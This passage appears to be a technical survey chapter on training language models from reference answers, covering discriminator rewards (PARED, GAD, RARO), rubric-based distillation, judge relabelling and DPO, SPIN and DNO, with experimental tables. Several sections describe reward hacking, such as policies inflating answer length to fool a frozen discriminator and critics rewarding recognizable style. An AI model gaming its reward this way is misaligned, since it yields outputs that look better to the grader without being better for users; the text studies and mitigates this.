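A developer can also keep the reference answers as positives but limit what the discriminator sees of each text. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tried this while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories. They combined a judge's verdict on each story with a discriminator's score for how human it seemed. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. When it read only another model's short descriptions of plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the judge's reward was higher.

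They also trained a model to fix bugs in computer programs, with human fixes as demonstrations. With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the model learned to make small changes like a human programmer's, but its programs passed their tests no more often than before. The discriminator received the complete program and the problem it was meant to solve, so it could in principle have learned to reward correct fixes. Damani and colleagues conclude that the style of an edit is easier to imitate than its correctness. Their full method gives the discriminator's reward only to programs that pass, and it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the changes small.

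Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, go further and reduce each answer to eight numbers. Their method, PARED, uses:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, given by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model;
- the proportions of five topics in the answer, found by a statistical topic model;
- the answer's length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has 44 weights and a constant, which can all be inspected, and the reward is log D. The discriminator gets no information about phrasing, so copying an author's favourite verbs doesn't raise the policy's reward. But PARED can't learn anything the eight features don't capture. Two of them also contain another model's judgment of quality, so the reward doesn't come from demonstrations alone.

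PARED first fits the discriminator on reference answers and answers from the starting policy. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using four new answers to each prompt and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. After a short warm-up, it refits the discriminator on every new batch, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers with matching reference answers.

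Despite the title, the demonstrations came from a model, GPT-5.1. It wrote 4,000 answers, half with instructions for addressing adults and half with much stricter instructions for addressing children. The policy receives only a neutral label for the audience, "Population: A" or "Population: B". Each audience has its own discriminator.

### Good at sorting, modest at choosing

Before training any policy, Wiliński and colleagues tested how well the discriminators could tell GPT-5.1's reference answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random reference answer scores higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and the discriminators reached 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children.

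They then used each discriminator to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. Excluding ties, a judge preferred the discriminator's choice to another answer picked at random 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% of the time for children. The result for adults is within the margin of error of no benefit.

Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for choosing among them to help much, despite the eight sets of instructions used to vary them. Also, a discriminator can get a high AUC from features that separate GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B, but these features help to choose between GPT-OSS-20B's answers only if they vary among those answers and correlate with quality. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sides, one with the special instructions and the other with neutral ones, the AUC fell from about 0.87 to 0.68. Much of the original accuracy therefore seems to have come from differences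 between the models, which include quality as well as style.

Still, selection with these eight features helped a little, whereas selection by a classifier of full reference answers made results worse in Sun and van der Schaar's experiment. The models and tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but the results fit the idea that hiding the wording removes some of the worst cues.

### DPO before and after SFT

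The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions. DPO took GPT-5.1's answers as chosen and saved Qwen answers as rejected. A third method skipped the discriminator and rewarded the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred each trained model to the original instruct model, leaving out ties, with a Gemma model as a second case:

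| | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO from the instruct model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| PARED from the instruct model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| PARED after SFT | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Average score from the instruct model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Average score after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

SFT alone accounts for most of the jump from 46.9% to 82.0%, so the jump is weak evidence that DPO on reference answers works once SFT has closed the style gap. DPO scored about 3 points below even when it started from the instruct model, and added 3 points to SFT's result when it started from the fine-tuned one. Either change could be due to chance. The same pattern with Gemma makes a real difference between the two starting points more plausible, though a small one.

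SFT also didn't narrow the style gap within the pairs. Wiliński and colleagues used the same rejected answers in both runs, so DPO after SFT still compared GPT-5.1's text with the original Qwen's, and the two were as easy to tell apart as before. SFT changed the policy and the frozen starting model. The policy had already learned much of the reference answers' content during SFT, so it mattered less if it then learned only to recognize which model wrote an answer during DPO. Testing whether a smaller style gap helps DPO itself would require new rejected answers from the fine-tuned model, as in SPIN.

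DPO may have changed the instruct model very little. The reference answers for children are refusals far more often than those for adults, and SFT learned this difference, winning 85.8% of comparisons for children. DPO from the instruct model won 47.3% for children and 46.6% for adults, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about either audience. The judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, which counts as a tie, in 344 of DPO's 800 comparisons, compared with 139 for SFT.

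The settings make this likely. DPO ran for 250 steps with β = 0.5, five times the value in the earlier example, where the margin was 4. With answers of about 500 tokens, the policy reaches that margin by making each token of the chosen answer 0.8% more likely and each token of the rejected one 0.8% less likely. It could make such a small change by learning any consistent difference in style, and the pair would then have almost no further influence on training. Either a superficial cue or too little training would explain the result. A DPO loss near zero would suggest a cue, and a loss still near 0.69 would suggest that training had barely begun.

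PARED did much better than DPO from the same start and with the same reference answers, but hiding the wording may not explain the gap, because the average of the two scores did just as well from the instruct model without any demonstrations. The discriminator seems to help only after SFT, where PARED raised SFT's 79.0% to 85.8% and the average score lowered it to 73.8%. One likely reason is that the helpfulness scorer gives refusals only 1 or 2 points out of 10, so the average score discourages the refusals needed in the children's answers, while PARED can learn a different balance for each audience. On Gemma, however, the plain average beat PARED by a wide margin from both starting points.

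Doing SFT first doesn't always help PARED either. On UltraFeedback prompts with reference answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED's win rate was 71.7% when training started from the instruct model and 66.6% when it started after SFT, a difference within the margin of error.

### A loophole in the length feature

After Qwen underwent SFT on GPT-5.1's answers, the discriminator could hardly distinguish Qwen's answers from the reference answers by the eight features (AUC 0.52). The discriminator took reference answers as positives and the fine-tuned model's answers as negatives, which Sun and van der Schaar expected to be the arrangement most prone to reward hacking. Wiliński and colleagues tried this arrangement with a discriminator fitted once and then frozen, and with one refitted throughout.

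The frozen discriminator had large positive weights on length and its square. For adults, Qwen's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, and these two terms alone multiply the odds of being a reference answer by about ten over that range. The reference answers averaged 532 tokens. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.08, so the discriminator nearly always rated Qwen's overlong answers as more like GPT-5.1's than GPT-5.1's own. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that falling discriminator accuracy means progress only if task performance also rises.

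With refitting, the average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. Once the policy's answers became too long, length no longer marked an answer as GPT-5.1's, and the new weights reflected this. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the model with the refitted discriminator 84.2% of the time.

Refitting didn't make the policy match the demonstrations more closely, though. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and the reference answers' features, and it tripled during the successful run after SFT, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The higher win rate must have come from something other than closer imitation, and they acknowledge that the judge may have rewarded style or length.

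They also removed length from the features and repeated the experiment. These are the win rates against the instruct model:

| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| With length, from the instruct model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length, after SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, from the instruct model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Without length, neither refitting nor SFT made much difference. PARED reached 84.6% starting from the instruct model, above the 79.0% for SFT alone. Wiliński and colleagues judged the runs with and without length in separate batches, so small differences between the two halves of the table mean little, but the batches are unlikely to explain a rise from 72.1% to 84.6%. In this experiment, removing length, a superficial cue, helped about as much as first fine-tuning the policy on the reference answers.

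A developer can do this only after finding the cue, which is easy when there are eight named features to check. Discriminators that take whole answers as input have no such list of features, so methods that use them, such as GAD and RARO, depend more on retraining the discriminator as the policy changes.

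## A discriminator retrained as the student improves

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) uses a discriminator that takes whole answers as input, and retrains the discriminator throughout the policy's training. Ye, Dong and colleagues developed GAD at Microsoft Research and described it in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). It is meant for learning from models such as GPT-5, where outsiders can see the text but not the token probabilities. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Papers on distillation call the policy the student and the model that writes the reference answers the teacher.

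### The training loop

GAD's discriminator D scores one answer at a time. It starts as a copy of the policy, with an extra layer that turns the internal state at the last token into a single number. For a prompt x with reference answer y and policy answer y′, the two models compete over the average of

−log σ( D(x, y) − D(x, y′) )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reference answer as the assumed winner. The discriminator is trained to minimize it by scoring the reference answer higher, and the policy is trained to maximize it. The policy can affect only D(x, y′), so in practice it is trained by reinforcement learning with that score as its reward.

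1. In a warm-up, the policy goes through SFT on the reference answers for one pass over the data, while the discriminator learns to score them above the policy's answers.
2. The policy then writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch, and the discriminator scores them.
3. The policy trains on these scores.
4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each combining the same reference answer with a different policy answer.
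5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the mean of the eight scores from its score and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After the warm-up, the policy therefore learns only from differences between its own answers, not from the reference text directly.

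### Results with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher

Ye and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-5-Chat answer them. They trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, making one warm-up pass over the data and two passes of the game. For the tests, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt and graded both answers out of 10. The score is the tested model's share of the two grades, so 50 means that its answers are as good as GPT-4o's. These are the results for the largest policy, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on LMSYS-Chat and three other sets of prompts:

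| | LMSYS-Chat | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | Tokens per answer on LMSYS-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 322 |
| SFT alone | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 319 |
| GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 329 |

The policy scored slightly higher than its teacher on LMSYS-Chat, and Ye and colleagues call the two comparable. The scale makes the differences look small. If GPT-4o gave its own answers 8 out of 10, the scores would correspond to grades of about 8.2 for SFT, 8.6 for the teacher and 8.7 for GAD.

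But imitation alone should have left the policy between its starting point and the teacher. On Vicuna, the policy and the teacher were almost level before training, and GAD still gained 1.6 points. Some of this may come from length, since GAD's answers on LMSYS-Chat were a third longer than the teacher's and GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail when grading. Reinforcement learning may also have made the policy more consistent, so it wrote fewer poor answers than the teacher.

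Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. Picking the best of dozens of checkpoints could by itself produce a lead of 0.4 over the teacher.

Human annotators also preferred GAD. They compared three of the GAD-trained models with their original versions and SFT-trained versions, and in almost all comparisons GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. They did not compare GAD with GPT-5-Chat, so the claim that the policy matched its teacher depends on GPT-4o's grades.

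Other teams found smaller gains. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GPT-5's answers, with one pass of adversarial training instead of two. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD scored 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5 points higher than SFT on three of the models and 0.5 points lower on the smallest.

### Frozen and retrained discriminators

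To test whether retraining matters, Ye and colleagues also trained a policy against a fixed discriminator. They first ran SFT for one pass, froze the policy, and trained the discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward.

With a fixed discriminator, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536, and no longer resembled the teacher's. Retraining the discriminator as the student improved led to no observed reward hacking over thousands of steps.

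The failure resembles PARED's length loophole, which refitting also closed. In GAD the correction was incomplete, since the chosen 14-billion-parameter policy still wrote answers a third longer than its teacher's, a difference the discriminator could in principle have penalized. Retraining is probably better at preventing runaway growth in one feature than at making the policy match the teacher on every feature.

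### When the two sources are too easy to tell apart

The warm-up mattered for both the policy and the discriminator. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full GAD scored 50.8 on LMSYS-Chat. Skipping the policy's warm-up lowered this to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below SFT's 49.2.

Ye and colleagues attribute the first drop to the large gap between the untrained policy and the teacher, which makes their answers easy for the discriminator to tell apart and weakens the training. In the second case, they say, the policy has a head start and the discriminator's feedback isn't informative enough. Using a discriminator larger than the policy didn't help either. A 3-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator. These results fit the idea that the two models should be evenly matched. However, skipping the policy's warm-up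 also removes whatever SFT would have taught it, so that test can't isolate the effect of easy discrimination.

GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so the reward doesn't directly become small when the discriminator can easily tell reference answers from the policy's. But the discriminator still has to rank the policy's own answers, and its loss doesn't train it to do that. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score of the policy's answers to a prompt, the loss is smallest when all of those answers have the same score. If the reference answer scores 4 and two policy answers both score 0, for example, the average loss is 0.018. If the policy answers score 2 and −2 instead, their average is still 0 but the loss rises to 0.065.

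A well-trained discriminator can still give different scores to different policy answers. If some of them have features that are more common in reference answers, the discriminator can lower its overall loss by scoring them higher. But if it already separates the two sources by one obvious cue, it gains little from finding such features.

Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5% of groups had nearly flat scores throughout a GAD run, meaning a spread below 15% of the overall spread. In such a group, GRPO gives two answers with scores of 2.00 and 2.01 advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if their scores were 0 and 4, so the policy may respond as strongly to noise as to a real difference.

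Their remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group's scores towards a bell-shaped distribution. It then exaggerates the larger score differences before GRPO uses them. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on LMSYS-Chat from 48.4 to 50.2. The added term contains no information about which answer is better, so the gain suggests that GAD's ranking contained useful information that training had been using poorly.

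A robotics experiment shows that making discrimination harder isn't enough to improve the policy. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot policy with a discriminator that reached 99.8% accuracy, and the policy did not improve. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% didn't help either. Training succeeded only in later runs that also used a higher learning rate for the policy, but those runs differed in other ways too.

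### What the discriminator rewards at parity

The opposite problem arises when the policy catches up with the reference answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) shows that the optimal scoring function under GAD's loss is the same as that of SPIN's ideal main player, log( p(y | x) / π(y | x) ), where p is the distribution of reference answers and π is now the current policy. If the two distributions match, every answer to a prompt gets the same score, so the scores provide no signal for changing the policy, as at SPIN's fixed point.

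A real discriminator never gives exactly equal scores, though, and GRPO rescales whatever differences remain to a standard spread, however small they are. Random errors should largely cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent difference in style won't, so it can set the direction of training even when it accounts for very little of the score.

The policies in these experiments had not reached that point. Ma and colleagues ran GAD on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the discriminator on new pairs before each of 748 updates. On average, it scored the reference answer higher 89.4% of the time. In the original experiments, GPT-4o rated a policy of the same size almost as highly as its teacher (50.8 against 51.7), so the discriminator was probably still relying heavily on differences that GPT-4o didn't count as quality. But some of those differences may have been real faults, because a stricter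 judge gave Ma and colleagues' GAD model only 39.6 on LMSYS-Chat.

If the policy becomes better than its teacher, the labels start to reward it for mistakes the teacher makes more often. Suppose 10% of reference answers contain an arithmetic slip and the policy has cut its own rate to 5%. A slip is then twice as common in reference answers, so it raises the ideal score by log 2, or 0.69, while a clean answer scores slightly below zero.

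GAD is still less likely than DPO to penalize a policy answer that is better than its reference answer. DPO directly lowers that answer's probability. GAD's discriminator also trains on the answer as the loser, but it computes the reward from only the prompt and the policy's answer. If the more accurate answer is usually the teacher's, an accurate policy answer can still earn a high reward on a prompt where the teacher made a mistake. The policy can therefore become more accurate than the teacher on individual prompts, and the reward penalizes accuracy only once the policy is more accurate in general.

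### Keeping old answers in the discriminator's training

A discriminator retrained only on new answers can also lose the ability to detect faults that the policy has stopped showing, and those faults may then return. Ma and colleagues address this by keeping a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each with its prompt, reference answer and old policy answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool, while the policy trains only on new answers.

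The pool changes the ideal score, because the policy's distribution in the formula becomes a mixture of new and old answers. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the policy currently writes it 20% of the time, so A's score exceeds B's by 2.77. If the older answers were evenly split between A and B, using them for half the batch reduces the difference to 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but the policy's latest change affects the reward less.

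By the same calculation, the pool causes a problem once the policy matches the teacher. If the policy has just reached 80% and the older answers are still evenly split, the difference should be zero, but the pool makes it 0.77, so the reward pushes the policy past the teacher. The effect is probably small in practice, because the pool covers only the last 16 steps and soon catches up when the policy settles.

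Ma and colleagues trained two models with three judges grading the results. These are averages over four sets of prompts, on the same scale as before:

| | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Qwen3.5-27B as judge | Gemma-3-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 48.1 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| SFT alone | 48.2 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| GAD | 48.7 | 42.6 | 45.1 |
| GAD with old answers | 49.9 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
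| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 46.0 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| SFT alone | 47.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 |
| GAD | 48.1 | 41.6 | 43.1 |
| GAD with old answers | 49.1 | 42.7 | 45.1 |

The pool raised both models' scores by 1 to 2 points under every judge. For Qwen, that is at least as much as GAD gained over SFT. The scores don't correct for length, so longer answers could explain part of the improvement.

The reason for the gain is less clear. In one pair of runs, the pool made the discriminator's accuracy steadier and cut the number of checks where it fell below chance from six to one. Six out of 748 checks is already very few, so preventing them probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

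### A critic that can call a tie

RARO, the method in *Escaping the Verifier*, replaces the numerical score with a critic that reasons in words. The critic receives a question with the reference answer and a policy answer, and either picks the better one or outputs a tie. The same language model serves as both policy and critic, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles.

The rewards depend on where the answers came from, even though the critic's task is to name the better one. In the mathematics experiments they are:

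| The critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

If the critic is 80% sure which answer is the reference, naming it earns 0.8 on average. Below 55% certainty, calling a tie earns more. When the answers are indistinguishable, guessing would earn the critic 0.5 on average and give the policy a random reward of 0 or 1, while a tie always gives the policy 0.6. RARO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so if every answer in a group ties, their advantages are all zero and the policy doesn't change.

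The tie option solves the problem of noise when the two answers are equally good, but it doesn't stop the critic from judging by style. If the critic can recognize the reference answer by its phrasing, it receives a reward of 1 for picking that answer and only 0.55 for choosing a tie, even when the policy's answer is just as good. It receives 0 for picking the policy's answer, even when that answer is better.

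Two of the three tasks leave little room for style. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. In both, the critic sees only final answers such as "y = x", without the policy's reasoning. The third task is writing poems from short prompts, with published poems as reference answers and GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows accuracy on the first two tasks and the share of wins against the published poem on the third:

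| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed almost as well as training with a program that checks each answer. On poetry it made a large gain, but the rewards of the policy and the critic swung up and down during training. *Escaping the Verifier* suggests that the critic may be responding to passing quirks in the poems, or that several styles may be equally good. The policy lost three quarters of its comparisons with the published poems, so this experiment can't show what happens once the policy's poems match the published ones.

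The DPO runs started from the SFT model and always used the reference answer as the preferred one. On Countdown, accuracy was 40.4% after the first round, 32.5% after the second and 32.2% after the third. Many puzzles have more than one solution, and the SFT model solved about 40% of the test puzzles, so a similar share of the first round's rejected answers were probably correct. A critic with a tie option could have scored those answers as equal to the reference.

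Removing the tie option lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the drop by itself is weak evidence that the option helps. Showing the critic one answer at a time gave 36.9% accuracy and much noisier rewards.

With the tie option, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties after 150 steps. The policy solves only about 41% of the test problems, so many of those ties were probably between a correct reference answer and a wrong one. In those cases, the critic rewards errors that it can't detect.

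RARO also draws half of its critic's training pairs from a buffer of all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as SFT alone. The critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, apparently because the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had stopped detecting, and eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie.

A further test shows that the critic learned something about correctness. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Every answer came from the same model, so recognizing the author couldn't have helped. In Sun and van der Schaar's experiment, by contrast, results got worse when a classifier trained on reference answers chose between a model's answers. RARO's critic can work through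 a problem before deciding, and the answers it compares have no prose style. Either difference could explain why it did better.

### Written criteria instead of a learned score

Rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD) scores the policy's answers against a rubric instead of training a discriminator. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the teacher, GPT-5.2, four of its own answers to a prompt and eight from the policy. The teacher writes 4 to 12 criteria that its answers tend to meet and the policy's tend to miss, and weights each from 1 to 5. In a separate step, it checks each policy answer against the criteria without seeing the reference answers. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

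One problem is to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd and 2024 is even. The criteria included giving an explicit final answer (weight 5), noticing the parity conflict (5), factorizing the first three terms (4), arguing coherently (5) and inventing no numbers (3). One policy answer met all of these except noticing the parity conflict and scored 17/22, or 0.77. Another guessed 337 after a made-up derivation and scored 5/22, or 0.23.

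The instructions forbid criteria that reward the teacher's wording, style or particular method. This targets superficial cues directly, but it relies on the teacher to follow them. Hong and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of answers scored well through tricks such as formatting or keyword stuffing.

They trained Qwen3-4B, without its step-by-step thinking mode, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

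| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2% |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5% |
| Criteria based on one reference answer and the policy's answers | 47.1% |
| Criteria based on the prompt alone | 60.8% |
| Criteria based on the prompt and reference answers | 61.4% |
| Criteria based on the prompt and the policy's answers | 62.3% |
| One overall grade from GPT-5.2 | 62.5% |
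| Full ROPD, with four reference answers and the policy's answers | 65.0% |

GAD did far worse than the other methods. Hong and colleagues suggest that the policy started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could immediately distinguish their answers and could no longer rank the policy's own. But GAD also gained almost nothing in thinking mode, where the policy started at 70.4%, much closer to the teacher's 80.8%. A simpler explanation is that a discriminator built from a 4-billion-parameter model often can't judge whether a solution is correct, while GPT-5.2 can.

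The reference answers contributed little. With criteria written from the prompt alone, the score already reached 60.8%, and the full method added about four points, little more than one problem out of 30. Most of the improvement seems to come from having GPT-5.2 assess the policy's answers during training. ROPD therefore needs the teacher during training, whereas GAD needs nothing more from it once it has written the reference answers. Hong and colleagues estimate that ROPD's calls to the teacher cost about $1,500 for a full run.

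Using one reference answer gave results nearly 14 points worse than using none. According to Hong and colleagues, criteria based on a single answer tend to include the answer's incidental choices, such as its method, and so penalize other valid solutions. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they wrote the prompt-only criteria once before training but rewrote the others as the policy changed. Still, the size of the drop is a reason for caution about any method that treats one reference answer as the standard.

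ROPD also behaves differently from GAD once the policy is as good as the teacher. An answer that is better than the teacher's can meet every criterion and earn the full reward, whereas GAD's discriminator would train on it as the rejected answer. If all eight answers meet every criterion, their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. But the instructions still tell the teacher to award most of the points for things that its own answers do and the policy's don't, and to expect the policy to earn less than half of the points. When the two are equally good, the teacher would have to look for faults that may not exist, and it could write criteria about trivial differences.

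## Asking a judge whether the reference still wins

SPIN, DPO on reference answers and GAD keep treating the reference answer as the winner even after the policy's answers have become as good. A developer can avoid this by showing both answers to a judge, usually a strong language model, and using the one the judge picks as the chosen answer.

### Relabelling orca_dpo_pairs

In all 12,859 pairs of Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo and the rejected one from a smaller Llama model. Intel's *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on these pairs, as were many other open models.

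In *Clean an existing preference dataset*, Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools, put the two answers of each pair in random order and had GPT-4-Turbo rate both. The ratings agreed with about 7,000 of the original labels, a little over half. GPT-4-Turbo rated the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs, and in about 4,000 it gave equal ratings or no usable ones. Where its ratings differed, it therefore reversed more than one in five labels. The chosen answers came from much stronger models than the rejected ones, and from the judge's own family, which probably helped them.

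Argilla then dropped the ties, swapped the reversed pairs, and kept only pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8. It also removed a few questions that appear in GSM8K's training data. This left 5,922 pairs. Argilla trained *distilabeled OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* on them with a recipe that another developer had used on the original pairs. It averaged 54.04 over four groups of benchmarks, compared with 53.51 for the model trained on the original pairs and 52.42 for the model before DPO. It scored 66.34 against 61.30 on GSM8K, and half a point lower on ARC, a set of science questions.

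These gains are small and may not come from correct labels, since the filter also removed pairs with mediocre chosen answers. The trained model wrote neither answer in each pair, so the experiment also can't show what happens when a policy's answers become as good as its references.

### When people preferred the model's summaries

Policies were overtaking reference answers well before DPO existed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. The reference answers were summaries the posters had added themselves. People chose between summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the references, so a reference summary could lose. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

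People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, won 43% of its comparisons. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won about 65%, even after a correction for length.

The references were often careless. One post came from a 20-year-old who wanted tips for a first ever date at the beach. The reference summary calls it a "First date after 3 years in a relationship", while the trained model's summary gets the point right and mentions the plan to cycle there. In a second dataset, of news articles, people preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary.

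The 43% matters most for methods that assume the reference wins. If someone had built SPIN's pairs with outputs from that larger model, which had been trained only by imitation, over two fifths of the labels would have been wrong in the first round.

### The arithmetic of wrong labels

Suppose the reference answer is better in 90% of pairs at first, 55% after some rounds, and 40% later on. Ignoring ties, always labeling it as preferred would make 10% of the labels wrong at first, then 45%, then 60%.

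Judges make mistakes too, so the table adds two hypothetical judges. The even-handed judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is better. The biased judge favors the reference's style, so it is right 95% of the time when the reference is better but only 65% of the time when the policy's answer is better.

| Reference is better in | Wrong labels, reference always wins | Wrong labels, even-handed judge | Wrong labels, biased judge |
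|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pairs | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 55% of pairs | 45% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% of pairs | 60% | 20% | 23% |

At first, the even-handed judge does worse than assuming the reference always wins, but it does better once the reference wins less often than the judge is right. An accuracy of 80% may be too high an estimate for a task like summarizing. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the people hired to compare summaries agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

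The biased judge makes more mistakes as the policy improves, and nearly all of them favour the reference. In the last row, it still chooses the reference in 59% of pairs, although the reference is better in only 40%.

Using a judge doesn't remove superficial cues either. If the judge prefers the reference answer in 90% of pairs, a policy that has learned only to recognize which source wrote each answer can still predict 90% of the labels. The cue becomes useless only when each source wins about half the time.

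### Six answers in one pool

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), developed at Microsoft Research, puts the reference answer into a pool with several of the policy's own. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from a goal that doesn't mention reference answers at all. They look for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. The reward r_t(x, y) is the probability that a judge prefers y to a fresh answer from the current policy π_t. A perfect round then gives

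π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp( r_t(x, y) / η )

where a larger η makes the step smaller. Rosset and colleagues prove that the new policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the old one.

The question about Southampton shows how this differs from SPIN. The policy answers buses, trains and cars with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Suppose the judge ranks cars above trains and trains above buses, and count a comparison between two identical answers as half a win. The answer "cars" then wins with probability 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75, "trains" with 0.35 and "buses" with 0.1. With η = 1, one round raises the share of cars from 50% to 62%, whereas a perfect round of SPIN with λ = 1 cut it to 10%. The dataset's preference for buses has no effect here, because the formula uses the judge's preferences instead of the dataset's probabilities. If the judge wrongly ranked buses first and cars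 last, the share of cars would fall to 38%.

Nobody can compute these win rates exactly, so the practical version uses scores:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo's reference answer joins them.
2. GPT-4-Turbo sees all six answers side by side and gives each a score of up to 6.
3. Only answers that score 5 or 6 can be chosen answers.
4. A rejected answer must score at least 2 points less than the chosen one, or at least 1 point less if the policy wrote the chosen one.
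5. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss and, as in SPIN, a fresh baseline for each round.

Suppose the reference scores 5 and the policy's answers score 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The reference is chosen in two pairs, against the answers that scored 3 and 2. The policy's best answer is chosen over all five others, including the reference, and its second-best is chosen over the three below it, which makes ten pairs in total. SPIN's rule would produce five pairs, with the reference chosen in all of them, even over the answer that scored 6.

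Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using a third of them in each round. These are the average scores and the numbers of new pairs:

| | Policy's average score | Reference's average score | Reference over policy | Policy over reference | Policy over policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.46 | 4.99 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
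| Round 2 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| Round 3 | 5.25 | 4.59 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

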